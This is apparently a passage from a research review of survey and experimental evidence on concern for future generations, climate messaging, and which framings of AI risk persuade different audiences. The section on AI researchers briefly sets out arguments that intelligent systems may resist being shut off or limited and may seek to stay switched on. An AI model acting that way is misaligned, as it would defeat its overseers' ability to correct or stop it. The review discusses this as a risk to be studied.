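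The two statements are compatible, however, just as a nurse can treat the most urgent patient first without thinking the others matter less. Rethink Priorities compared each person's two answers in this sample and in a second one that matched the British population. Between 47% and 61% agreed more strongly with helping people in need now, while between 18% and 34% agreed more strongly with equal importance.

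### How many lives later are worth one life now?

People can easily say they care about future generations, so economists ask them to choose between helping people now and helping people later. For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone. In one question, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 in 25 years. The government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. Programme A would save the 100 people now, and Programme B would save the 200 later. Interviewers then made Programme B more attractive to people who had chosen A, and less attractive to people who had chosen B.

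The median respondent considered saving six people in 25 years equivalent to saving one today. Over 100 years, the number rose to about 45. These answers imply discount rates (the yearly percentage by which a future benefit counts for less) of roughly 7% over 25 years and 4% over 100. Some respondents, 38%, preferred saving 100 people now to saving 4,000 in 25 years, while about 10% chose to save people in the future even when it meant saving fewer lives.

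If the median respondent trusts that Programme B will do what the interviewer promises, her answer implies that she values a life in 25 years at a sixth of a life today. But a respondent who values the two lives equally, and sees only a one in six chance that the programme will be both necessary and effective, would also want it to save six people for every one saved now.

Cropper and colleagues asked people who always chose to save lives in the present to explain why. Among those who had considered programmes 25 and 50 years away, 31% said that technology would provide ways to save people later, and 15% said that the future was uncertain. Neither answer implies that future people matter less. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which comes closer to implying that.

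In a 2003 paper, a researcher tested how much wording matters by giving 401 people different versions of questions about how they value current and future generations. The answers varied widely because some versions brought considerations such as uncertainty to mind and others excluded them. Answers to many versions showed no preference for the current generation.

The preference for saving people today can disappear when a survey lets respondents answer "equally good". SoGive offered that answer when it asked 502 people whether it is morally better to save one person today or one person who will exist 500 years from now. Of these, 240 preferred the person today, 18 preferred the future person, and nearly half expressed no preference. The households in the American survey had to pick a programme. If both programmes saved the same number of lives, someone who valued those lives equally would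 probably have chosen based on a small doubt about the future, and the researchers would have counted that person as valuing future lives less.

### Does stating the odds help?

If uncertainty causes the trouble, one remedy is to tell people the odds. The psychologists Kyle Fiore Law, Stylianos Syropoulos and Liane Young, who have published much of the recent research on this subject, did so with one other colleague in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (2024). They had Americans choose between a 50% chance of saving one person now and a varying chance of saving one person in the future. On average, people switched to the person 100 years away when the chance of saving them reached 58.4%. If people weighed lives in proportion to the odds, they valued a life 100 years away at 0.86 of a present one (50 ÷ 58.4).

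The researchers also reversed the question, fixing the odds for the future person and varying them for the present one. In another experiment they offered ten future lives instead of one. The same calculation gives very different results:

| Question | Value of one life in 100 years, in present lives |
|---|---|
| Cropper and colleagues: 45 lives later for one now | 0.02 |
| Law and colleagues: one life against one, future odds vary | 0.86 |
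| Law and colleagues: one life against one, present odds vary | 0.73 |
| Law and colleagues: ten future lives against one, future odds vary | 0.10 |
| Law and colleagues: ten future lives against one, present odds vary | 0.09 |

Someone who would accept a 58.4% chance for one future life should accept about 6% for ten, but people still wanted 51.8%. They seem to have looked for decent odds and paid little attention to the number of lives. The averages also leave out everyone who didn't switch clearly from one option to the other, which left only 154 of the 489 participants in one version. Neither 0.86 nor 0.02 is a reliable estimate of how much Americans value a future life.

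These experiments are more reliable as evidence that people favor present lives over future ones than as a measure of how strongly they do. In all of them, people accepted worse odds for a present life than for a future one, and they required better odds the further away the future person was. But each additional year of distance mattered less. When there was one life on each side and the future odds varied, the value of the future life fell to 0.86 over the first century and then only to 0.76 over the following 99,900 years.

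The later experiments varied how certain people could be that an action would help the future. Law and colleagues conclude that certainty increases concern, and that people don't just use uncertainty to excuse a lack of concern they already had. This suggests that advocates may achieve more by showing how today's decisions would affect later generations than by arguing that those generations matter.

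### How far does concern reach?

Researchers have also asked people directly how many generations should count. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, showed about 500 Americans a list of the present generation and the next fifty, each covering 25 years. Participants placed each generation somewhere between the inner circle of their moral concern and entirely outside it. On average, their concern extended 28 generations, or about 700 years.

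Answers must have bunched towards the two ends of the scale, with many people stopping after a few generations, many others including nearly all 50, and very few answering near that average. The standard deviation was 21 generations, close to the largest possible with that average, which is about 25.

The range of possible answers may also have influenced what people chose. The same participants, who could answer up to fifty, thought that society should keep about 17 generations in mind when it makes collective decisions. The group had earlier asked other Americans almost the same question without that limit, and the answers of most of those participants averaged nine (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*). Even nine is probably too high for the typical person, since the answers were so spread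 out that a few very large numbers must have raised the average. The question also began by calling the duty to protect the world for future generations a "universal value", which makes it awkward to answer zero.

Two further studies in the same paper covered 100 generations. In one, participants divided 100 points of moral concern, so distant generations were almost certain to get small scores. In the other, they rated how obliged they felt to help each group of generations, with no fixed total. In both studies, concern fell almost to zero after about fifty generations. In the odds experiment, however, a life 100,000 years away kept three quarters of its value, so people can appear nearly indifferent to the distant future on one measure and almost impartial on another.

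A minority of people seem to care equally about future people, however far away in time they are. Law and colleagues found this attitude, which psychologists call impartial intergenerational beneficence, in 20 to 25% of respondents. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) developed a scale that separates it from ordinary concern for future generations. People with this attitude give more to charities that focus on the future. When asked how many generations should count in collective decisions, they named about 19, more than other people did.

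People who agree strongly with longtermist beliefs identified more with their community, their compatriots and humanity as a whole (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024), although critics of longtermism suspect them of neglecting the living. This correlation is based on self-reports, and someone who likes to give generous answers will score high on all of these questions. The share of people who agree strongly is also hard to reconcile with reactions to the word "longtermism", which the American public ranked last among nine ideas. Perhaps many people hold something like the attitude but don't recognise it under that name.

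### Why does concern produce so little priority?

People can care about future generations and still have good reasons to help people alive today first. They may think that future generations will be richer and better at solving their own problems, or that nothing they do now will make much difference. In the survey for MacAskill's book, more than half of respondents mentioned climate change or the environment when they explained whether people can affect things a thousand years from now. People can connect climate change to effects in the distant future, but they may not be able to do the same with AI.

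In five studies with 1,652 participants, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) found in *Moral Future-Thinking* that people tend to give present generations more moral standing than future ones. Reviewing earlier experiments, they report that most people rate someone who helps a larger number of future people as morally worse, less trustworthy and a worse leader than someone who helps fewer people nearer the present. An advocate who presents AI safety as a sacrifice for distant generations may therefore lose some of the audience's trust as well as its interest.

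Law, Syropoulos and Young offer a more hopeful explanation: people underestimate how much others care about future generations. A separate group of about 500 Americans guessed that their compatriots' concern ran out after 21 generations, but the average reported was 28. Two of the psychologists, summarizing the research in The Conversation (2026), write that concern for future generations is "rarely voiced in everyday conversation". People who think they are alone in this concern may keep quiet. The researchers call this pluralistic ignorance, in which individuals wrongly believe that few others share their attitude.

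Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025) found the same misperception in eight studies of support for institutions that would represent and protect future generations. Americans of both parties supported these institutions and vastly underestimated how many others did. Telling people the true level of support increased their own. Campaigns could find this a promising approach, but the misperception can't explain most of the gap between concern and priority. The difference between 21 and 28 generations is small beside the disagreement among individuals, and people would still have to choose between present and future needs even if they knew what others thought. People's guesses about others could even predict behaviour better than their descriptions of themselves, if they judge others by what they do and describe themselves by what they would like to do.

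### Grandchildren and people many centuries away

Before designing its survey, SoGive talked to people in coffee shops. According to one of its researchers, a hundred years from now felt close to them because they could imagine their grandchildren being alive. Five hundred years felt like the far future, as did 1,000 and 5,000, with no difference between them. He had only about four long conversations, so this is just an impression, but it fits the experiments in which the value people place on a life falls more over the first century than over any later one. It also suggests that an advocate gains little by telling the public that humanity could last a million years instead of a thousand.

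A message about grandchildren requires much less concern for the unborn than one about the distant future. Nearly everyone says they care about people two or three generations ahead, and some of those people are already alive. Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) points out that many children alive today will still be alive in 2100, so no clear line separates present generations from future ones. Someone who cares only about living people can therefore accept most of an appeal to the next eighty years.

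Cropper and colleagues found that people with children under 18 at home discounted future lives more steeply than others when the later programme was 25 or more years away. The difference was about 1.45 percentage points a year, so over 25 years they would want roughly 44% more future lives than others would in exchange for one today. The researchers suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are still children. If so, parents of a six-year-old may respond more to a danger in the next ten years than to one in 2050, when the child will be an adult.

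Some of the usual reasons for discounting future lives apply poorly to extinction. Respondents who expected technology to save people later were thinking of pollution, which a future society can clean up, or whose diseases it can cure. Nobody would be left to repair an extinction, and with AI the technology is itself the danger. An advocate could make this point to someone who expects future people to solve their own problems, and it applies to grandchildren as well as to people in the year 3000.

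Appeals to humanity's long-term potential face another difficulty. The pollution victims in these studies will exist whether or not they die early, whereas extinction soon would mean that later generations never exist. A person may want future people to have good lives but see no loss if there are fewer of them. In the survey for MacAskill's book, respondents compared two equally happy civilisations that each last a million years, one with ten billion people in every generation and the other with one billion. On a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), the average was 3.56, slightly in favour of the smaller, and 125 of the 403 respondents had no preference.

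Many of those who strongly preferred the smaller civilisation mentioned resources or crowding, although the question ruled out such problems. The result therefore probably understates how much they value extra lives. But the respondents had just read a passage arguing that a larger population is better, and most weren't persuaded. Bostrom's case for preventing extinction multiplies a tiny reduction in risk by 10¹⁶ future lives, so people who are indifferent to the number of lives have no reason to find it persuasive.

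## What has climate communication found about appeals to future generations?

Climate campaigners have long asked people to act for the sake of future generations, and researchers have tested that appeal on a scale nobody has attempted for AI. Campaigners on both issues ask the public to make sacrifices now to prevent harm that is mostly in the future.

Climate change and AI risk differ in ways that limit the comparison. Climate change is gradual, and people can already see it in heatwaves and floods. Its worst effects will fall on later generations, so a speaker who mentions them is describing the people who will suffer most. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years has a different reason to mention children, since the listener would die with them. Climate studies also have the same limit as the pollution surveys, because most of the future victims will be born whatever we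 do.

Most people also already accept that climate change is a problem. The research website Our World in Data describes a survey by Peter Andre and colleagues of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries, which found that 89% wanted more political action and 69% said they would contribute at least 1% of their income. Climate campaigners can build on that support, but people warning about AI may first have to convince others that the danger is real.

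### Protecting the planet for the next generation

The most quoted result comes from a summer 2023 survey of 57,968 people in 23 countries by the Potential Energy Coalition, an American non-profit that applies marketing methods to climate campaigns. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, 71% already supported immediate government action on climate change and 13% did not.

The coalition showed some respondents a short narrative and compared them with a control group that saw none. It measured the share who gave government action the strongest possible support, 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Later Is Too Late* reports that a narrative about protecting future generations raised that share by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 7 points for one about holding polluters accountable and 3 for one about the progress already made. The generational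 narrative came first in every country, but that result is less trustworthy than the average, because a four-point lead is small when about 2,000 people per country are divided among several groups.

The survey also compared people's reasons for wanting action. The National Observer (2024) quotes the coalition's finding that protecting the planet for the next generation was 12 times more popular than creating jobs. The ratio is so large partly because few people support climate policy for the sake of jobs. The Hill's *Broad global majorities support urgent climate action* makes a more useful comparison, reporting that protecting the planet for future generations was about twice as powerful a motive as protecting one's own health, or oneself from extreme weather. In this comparison, people cared more about the next generation than about themselves. But the personal dangers were illness and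 extreme weather, and a warning that the listener will probably die is a much stronger appeal to self-interest.

The coalition's winning message also combined a deadline, "later is too late", with a mention of children. Jessica Lu, who works on strategy at the coalition, described it in Health Policy Watch's *Love for future generations motivates people to support climate action* as "the urgency to act for our kids, for what we love". This test can't separate the effect of mentioning children from the effect of the deadline. Most respondents already supported action, so some of the 11 points must have come from people who moved from 4 to 5, which strengthens a campaign without converting its opponents.

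The coalition ran another message test in six rich democracies at the end of 2025, with about 41,100 people and 11 narratives. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026), which paid for it, reports that messages about consequences did best, including those about the effects of an overheating planet on daily life, the health risks of pollution, and the unfair costs to ordinary households. The narrative closest to the 2023 winner, about preserving nature for future generations, tied for first in Britain with a gain of 9 points.

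In a separate test, respondents chose between a message in favour of climate action and the strongest opposing message, that climate limits mean higher bills for families. Canadian respondents chose "Protect What You Love for Future Generations" 62% of the time, the highest rate for any message in any country. Britain was the only country where a message about energy security did better than the generational one.

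Despite this, the Potential Energy Coalition's *A broader audience & greater impact* (2026) recommends less moralising and more emphasis on costs that people feel now. The Arthur Vining Davis Foundations, which funded some of the coalition's research, report that health risks and energy bills worked better on moderate and centre-right audiences than moral urgency or "future catastrophe". The appeal to future generations may not have weakened since 2023, because the coalition changed the list of messages between the two tests. But campaigners who cite the 2023 result as proof that people will put the next generation first should know that the coalition now emphasises the present.

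Climate messages about jobs did badly in both rounds, but they promised new jobs, whereas warnings about AI concern the loss of existing ones. These results don't show that jobs are a poor theme for AI.

### Letters to a child who will be grown up

In an even broader comparison, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries (*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, 2024). They collected the ideas from other researchers and had experts criticise them before the trial. Each participant did one of the 11 exercises or, in the control group, read a passage of Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

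Three of the exercises bear on the framings of AI risk:

- **Letter to a future generation.** Participants thought of a child under five and imagined that child in about 2055, aged 30 and with a family. They wrote a letter for the child to find then, describing what they had done to leave a healthy planet and how they wanted to be remembered.
- **Reducing psychological distance.** Participants read about recent disasters in their own region. Americans read about the record heatwave of 2021 and about Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. They then wrote about how climate change would affect them, their friends and their families, imagining it "happening today".
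- **Negative emotion.** Participants read scientific facts about the effects of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style.

The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for nine climate policies, and willingness to share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. Participants could also do a tedious task, picking out certain numbers from pages of 60, and each completed page paid for a real tree, up to eight. A different exercise did best on each of the first three measures, and none did best on tree planting.

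| Outcome | Best exercise | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Reducing psychological distance | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | Letter to a future generation | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share | Negative emotion | 12.1% |
| Trees planted (0 to 8) | None | The letter, reduced distance and negative emotion all appeared to lower the number |

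The appeal to a future adult increased support for policy the most, while the exercise about the present strengthened belief the most. Both gains were tiny. Belief already averaged 85.7 and policy support 72.2, which left limited room for improvement, but the small gains are also a reason to doubt that one good message will transform opinion.

The exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have planted fewer trees because they were tired and wanted to finish. When the researchers adjusted for time, five exercises appeared to increase planting, but the letter was not one of them. An exercise that made the problem feel huge may also have made planting a single tree seem pointless.

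Gloomy facts increased sharing even among people who didn't believe in climate change, but they reduced support for climate policy among people with low or moderate belief. Writing the letter increased policy support across nearly the whole range of belief. If reactions to AI are similar, a frightening message could spread widely and still reduce doubters' support for the laws it promotes. An appeal about children might be safer with doubters, though the letter could also have worked better because people who write their own letter choose arguments they find convincing.

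One of the 11 exercises told participants how many of their compatriots considered climate change a global emergency. It had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing, which bears on the hope that people would do more for future generations if they knew how many others cared about them. Academics forecast the results for Americans better than the general public did on belief and policy support, but neither group predicted the effects on tree planting. That is some reason to distrust an advocate's instinct about which message will make people act.

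### Imagining your own future or a child's

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025), an American trial, comes closer to comparing a personal threat with a threat to the next generation. The researchers randomly assigned 7,624 adults to one of 17 exercises or a control group. In one exercise, participants wrote a version of the letter to a child or teenager they knew, to be delivered in 2050. In another, they imagined living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented.

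Imagining one's own bad future had the largest effect on people's intentions to act, closely followed by the letter. Both increased intentions to act individually, such as by driving less, and collectively, such as by volunteering or contacting a representative. The letter did more to increase intentions to share petitions. Imagining a bad future for a fictional stranger had a smaller effect.

Imagining a *good* future did not raise intentions, whether participants pictured themselves or a stranger in it. That counts against the psychology professor's hunch, in the comments on Alexander's post, that the public would respond better to hope than to alarm. But hope was part of the response to the letter, which also increased anger and determination. The personal disaster increased anger, fear and people's sense of risk. The letter may have worked because it joined a threat to something the writer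 could do about it.

All participants already believed in climate change, because the researchers excluded anyone who denied it or denied that humans cause it. Liberals also outnumbered conservatives. The trial measured intentions. The researchers had meant to track how many people clicked through to sign a petition, but a programming error lost some of the data. For AI, the result suggests that "this could happen to you" and "this could happen to your child" might motivate worried people about equally. It is weak evidence about how to make people worry in the first place.

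### When the child writes back

Having people write letters is slow, so *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* tested whether a chatbot could write them instead. The trial included 1,654 American parents whose youngest child was 15 or under. Some read a factual report on two possible climates in 2050, one after decisive climate action and one after little action. Others read about the same two futures in a letter from an unnamed person living in 2050. The rest gave their child's name, age and location, and read a letter that seemed to come from that child as an adult.

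The letters measurably raised empathy with people in 2050, but not policy support or donations. A letter from the parent's own child did no better than one from a stranger. Empathy rose by 0.63 points after the stranger's letter and 0.54 after the child's. When the researchers offered each parent a 50-cent bonus to keep or give to a tree-planting charity, similar numbers donated after each letter.

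Parents who read the letters felt more strongly than parents who read the report that one future was good and the other bad, but they also thought the good future was less likely. Parents who thought the good future more likely also tended to be more supportive of climate policy, so the letters may have gained some support through empathy and lost some through pessimism. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they treat it cautiously.

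This failure conflicts less with the letter-writing results than it seems to. The best result for policy support in the 63 countries was a gain of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, or about 0.16 points on the parents' seven-point scale. The parents' trial could easily have missed an effect that small, since its margin of error allows for a gain of up to 0.18 from the stranger's letter and 0.14 from the child's. Its control group also read about climate change, whereas the control group in the 63-country trial read Dickens.

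The main analysis left out the many parents who didn't read both futures. If the three groups began at equal size, it included about 82% of the parents given the report, but only 64% of those given the stranger's letter and 59% of those given the child's letter. The parents who kept reading a long letter were probably more interested than average, which should have made the letters look more effective, but the letters still showed no benefit.

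The contrast suggests that writing to a child may have an effect that reading a child's letter does not. AI safety campaigners mostly use posters, speeches and short videos, which people only read or watch. The evidence for appeals that invoke children is weakest for that kind of message, apart from the Potential Energy Coalition's tests, in which respondents only saw a narrative.

### Wanting to be remembered well

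Writing to a child also appeals to people's wish to leave a good legacy, which has little to do with the child's welfare. Stylianos Syropoulos and Ezra Markowitz designed the exercise in the 63-country trial, and they asked writers to say how they wanted future generations to remember them. In an earlier experiment by Syropoulos and colleagues, summarised in the letters paper, people who wrote to their future child cared more about their legacy and gave more to environmental causes than people who saw a general message.

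Being watched by their own child also seems to influence parents. The same paper describes a 2022 experiment by Helena Fornwagner and Oliver Hauser in which parents invested substantially more in voluntary climate action when their own child watched them than when a stranger's child did.

The wish to be remembered well is a promising motive for climate campaigners to appeal to, because someone will be alive to remember what their audience did. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be. An advocate could still ask, "What will you tell your daughter you did when companies were building this?", but that question assumes the daughter survives. It suits a campaign about how AI should be governed, or about a danger people can still avert, better than one that tells them they will probably all die soon.

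Most people also have something to put in a climate letter, because they have cut down on driving or meat, or at least know that they could. Very few have done anything about AI, and a parent asked to describe their efforts might feel embarrassed. That could prompt them to start acting, or to stop thinking about the subject.

### Does it help to make the danger feel closer?

Much of this research rests on psychological distance, meaning how far removed something feels from a person's own life. A danger can feel distant because it lies in the future, will happen somewhere else or to other kinds of people, or may not happen. The idea matters for AI because Nanda and Alexander in effect advise reducing that distance.

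Early studies found that people who saw climate change as distant worried less and were less willing to act, so making it feel closer seemed the obvious solution. Sinclair and colleagues cite figures showing that about 40% of Americans say climate change has had little or no effect on their communities and don't expect much in the next 30 years.

Later reviews complicated this. As the letters paper recounts, Maiella and colleagues (2020) found that people who felt closer to climate change generally did more about it, though some studies found no relationship or the opposite one. Keller and colleagues (2022) found that researchers defined and measured distance inconsistently. Van Valkengoed and colleagues (2023) argued that most people already see climate change as real and immediate, and that those who see it as distant don't necessarily do less.

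Supporters of reducing psychological distance point to the 63-country trial. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (December 2025) notes that reducing distance strengthened belief the most in that trial. It argues that the letter exercise, which raised policy support the most, also worked by making the future feel socially closer. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (late 2025) found that reducing distance consistently made people more willing to exert effort for the climate, a more encouraging result than the fall in tree planting.

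An exercise meant to make climate change feel closer can work for another reason. The four outcomes in the 63-country trial did not include how close climate change felt. Sinclair and colleagues did measure it, and the letter and the imagined disaster raised people's intentions without making climate change feel closer in time, place or social terms. Anger and a sense of being able to act were more plausible causes. The exercise meant to reduce distance in the larger trial also contained a lot of information, including real disasters and their death tolls, which could have strengthened belief whether or not people felt closer to those disasters.

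A climate campaigner can make the danger feel close by pointing to a hurricane that has already happened, so the listener does not have to trust a forecast. Telling someone that AI may kill them within ten years also brings the danger nearer, but only if they believe the date, and earlier dates had little effect on people in Menon and Zhang's experiment. The AI equivalent of the hurricane is an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, which may be why that example seemed to work in the Engagious focus groups.

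### Whose future did the climate studies test?

Campaigners and researchers use the phrase "future generations" for people who are surprisingly close to us:

| Research | Who stood for the future |
|---|---|
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | A child under five today, aged 30 in about 2055 |
| Sinclair and colleagues | A child or teenager the participant knows, as an adult in 2050 |
| *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* | The parent's own child, or an unnamed person, in 2050 |
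| Potential Energy Coalition | "The next generation", which its staff also call "our kids" |

Nearly all of these people are alive now. The research supports only the part of the descendants framing that concerns today's children. None of the studies asked anyone to write to a person in the year 3000, or compared appeals about a grandchild with appeals about humanity's next million years. An advocate who says that protecting future generations is the strongest motive for climate action, and concludes that longtermism would be popular too, is using "future generations" in two senses, as the messages MacAskill quoted do.

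The result that transfers best is that asking people to think about a particular child can slightly increase their support for climate policies. Whether it would do the same for AI policies depends partly on what the message says will happen to the child. Climate letters concern the kind of world a child will grow up in, and most writers can imagine that child at 30 with a family. If an AI catastrophe comes within ten years, the child may never reach that age, and the appeal becomes a warning about the death of the listener's child. That warning could be far more powerful than anything in the climate studies, or so unpleasant that people refuse to consider it.

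Researchers could test this by slightly changing the letter exercise. One group would write to a child they know about what they did while AI companies were building dangerous systems, another would imagine their own life in a future where those systems had escaped control, and a third would write to someone living a thousand years from now. All three groups could answer the same questions on AI policy and choose whether to sign a real petition.

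## Which audiences respond to which framing?

The climate and AI studies mostly report averages over whole populations, but campaigners usually address narrower groups. In a comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill argued that the best message depends heavily on the listener. He thought fans of Ezra Klein's podcast and fans of the economist Tyler Cowen's respond to very different ideas, even though the two audiences are similar compared with the wider world. Most of the evidence divides people into broader categories, by age, sex, party or profession.

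Even a correct subgroup result can mislead. According to Rethink Priorities, Democrats rated every cause higher than Republicans did in the American survey that compared moderate and controversial wordings. An advocate can learn from this which party is more favorable, but not which appeal to use with either. Using different appeals for each party would make sense only if the parties ranked the appeals differently, and few of the studies were large enough to detect such a difference.

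### Younger and older people

In Rethink's American survey of names and descriptions, younger people rated longtermism higher than older people did, whether they read the description alone or with the name. The British survey showed the same trend. But young people in both countries still rated longtermism low compared with the other ideas on the list, and the American trend depends on two age brackets with relatively few respondents. Younger Britons also gave higher ratings to effective altruism, effective giving and climate action, so they may rate idealistic projects higher in general. SoGive's survey in Britain adds some support for an age difference, suggesting that older people place less moral value on the far future.

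The tendency of some people to rate every message highly matters less in the MaxDiff test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, because it made people choose between messages. Existential risk did less badly among people aged 18 to 24 than in most other groups, though they still ranked it fourth of the six themes. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. Trippenbach and his coauthors conclude that younger people are more receptive to abstract or collective appeals.

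That may be true, but the groups were small. People aged 18 to 24 make up about an eighth of American adults, so the test probably included around 125 of them. With so few people, chance could easily account for the difference between fourth and fifth place.

Age also changes what a warning means to the listener. Alexander addressed his pitch to people under about fifty, because someone much older may not expect to be alive when the danger arrives. In the MaxDiff test, messages about children and jobs did best with older respondents, particularly people of 65 and over with adult children. Most Americans of that age have retired, so they were probably not afraid of losing their own jobs. The Seismic team suggests they may have been thinking of their children's and grandchildren's prospects. If so, older people might be a good audience for the descendants framing, and the result would count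 against the team's theory that people engage mainly with what affects them personally. But someone who wants to protect a grandchild from chatbots or unemployment may still dismiss a warning that AI will take over the world.

### Women, parents and political parties

Women responded more strongly than men to the messages about children. In Rethink's American survey of causes, women were as sympathetic as men, or slightly more so, to both wordings of almost every cause, including AI. The exception was digital sentience, where the more controversial wording put women off much more than men. In Seismic's five-country survey, women were more worried than the average respondent about AI's negative effects. These results suggest that women are a somewhat friendlier audience for warnings about AI in general and that messages about children are a good choice for them, but they don't show that women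 prefer appeals to future generations.

People without children ranked the children theme second of the six, so it doesn't appeal only to parents. In Seismic's survey, 52% of parents were worried about their child forming a friendship with an AI, and 69% about a romantic relationship. Both could happen this year, which fits the finding by Cropper and colleagues that people with children at home discounted future lives more steeply than others did.

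The party gap in Rethink's surveys is a more reliable finding, because Rethink has seen it in other studies too. It was widest for climate change. It is much harder to establish whether the parties react differently to the word "extinction". About 700 people read the moderate wording of the AI cause, and about 700 read the one about extinction. If a third of each group identified with each party, roughly 230 Democrats and 230 Republicans would have read each wording. Rethink warns that its pilots could reliably identify only fairly large differences, especially between demographic groups.

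Seismic also grouped people by outlook. It asked respondents in five countries to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, and used the answers to sort them into 20 segments. The paper recommends two segments as the easiest to mobilise:

- **Tech-Positive Urbanites** are well educated, use AI a lot and join protests more than most people. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.
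- **World Guardians** are fairly affluent, slightly older than average and socially progressive. They feel that their own jobs are safe, but are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations.

World Guardians seem most open to the descendants framing, and Urbanites to warnings about jobs. The recommendation rests on what these groups said about their worries and civic habits, not on how they reacted to any message, because the segments come from a June 2025 survey and the message test was a separate October study with only American respondents.

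### AI researchers

AI researchers are a small audience, but they matter to advocates as possible recruits and as people whom journalists and officials consult. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates put two arguments to them:

- Highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous.
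- Highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals, and this is dangerous.

The researchers were divided over both arguments. Some who rejected the first thought that the normal course of AI development would solve the problem, or that testing would catch faults before release. The most common replies to the second were that designers wouldn't give a system such incentives and that humans or other AI systems would monitor it. These objections are about engineering, and neither Alexander's warning nor an appeal to future generations would address them.

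Researchers who expected AI to eventually match humans were more open to both arguments. About a fifth of the researchers thought it never would, and telling them "you and everyone you know could die" gives them no reason to reconsider. These conversations took place before ChatGPT, so fewer researchers probably hold that view today.

Five or six months after the interview, 51% of the researchers said it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Few other results about persuasion on AI risk look as good, but these are self-reports with no comparison group, from people who had each had a long one-to-one conversation with the interviewer.

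In a pilot study that Gates also helped to run, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, about 28 machine-learning researchers read or watched eight introductions to the subject and rated how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each. They preferred *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Gates's own talk about the interviews and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman came next. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, just behind an essay by Ajeya Cotra, although both are popular with effective altruists.

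In their comments, the researchers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence.

The exact ranking is unreliable. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 out of 7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and a reader calculated that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 29% of the time if the two were equally popular. The researchers also all went through the material in the same suggested order and could see who had written it, so they may have been responding to a familiar name, a technical style or a milder claim. Another reader noticed that the best-liked pieces were less forceful about existential risk. Using them may win an advocate more approval, but it may also draw researchers towards problems that have little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

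In a randomised test, short readings about AI and technology changed experts' views little in either direction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and gave each of them one of four readings. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Three of the readings were a piece by Stuart Russell, coauthor of a leading AI textbook, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, and an older warning about technology by Bill Joy. The control group read a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction.

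The experts found Russell's text the most convincing. They were slightly more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the test could have detected only a large effect. The result does suggest that five minutes of reading won't greatly change experts' opinions, whichever text they read.

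Before the reading, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought that artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about. Some of those who thought researchers should be concerned must also have held one of the other two views.

Field suspects that much of the doubt comes from unfamiliarity with the basic concepts. Some 63% of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to say that the risks are overstated. The correlation is weak (r = −0.23), and other explanations fit it equally well. People who already worry about AI have a reason to learn these concepts, and about 9% of the sample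 were safety researchers, who tend to be both knowledgeable and worried. If Field is right, explaining the concepts would persuade sceptical researchers better than changing the emotional appeal.

For recruitment, the choice between appealing to present or future generations may matter less than advocates assume. Of 55 interviewees who told Gates whether they would work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want), 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of them wanted to learn more about the problem first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who declined wanted to see the danger in current systems. A well-defined problem that researchers can start on soon could attract more of them than a better description of what is at stake.

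### Students and effective altruists

Effective altruists have recruited heavily at universities. *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA* (Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis, 2022) found that 8.8% of students at New York University were extremely sympathetic to the movement's basic ideas after a short introduction. Only 14.5% of these students already knew what effective altruism was. An estimated 7.5% of all students would be very sympathetic but had never heard of it. That is a sizeable audience, but the study measured sympathy for effective altruism in general, and a student who wants charities to be effective may have no interest in the far future.

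In a survey of students, 47.9% of a group who seem to have accepted that existential risk is high did not consider reducing it a global priority. In the 2022 debate, Nanda had expected people who accept the probability of catastrophe to agree mostly about what to do. James Lucassen, commenting on the survey, took the figure as a sign that the shorter pitch may be weaker than it seems to insiders, and wondered whether an argument about the size of the future would persuade these students. It might, but they could also have had other reasons, such as doubting that anyone can reduce the risk.

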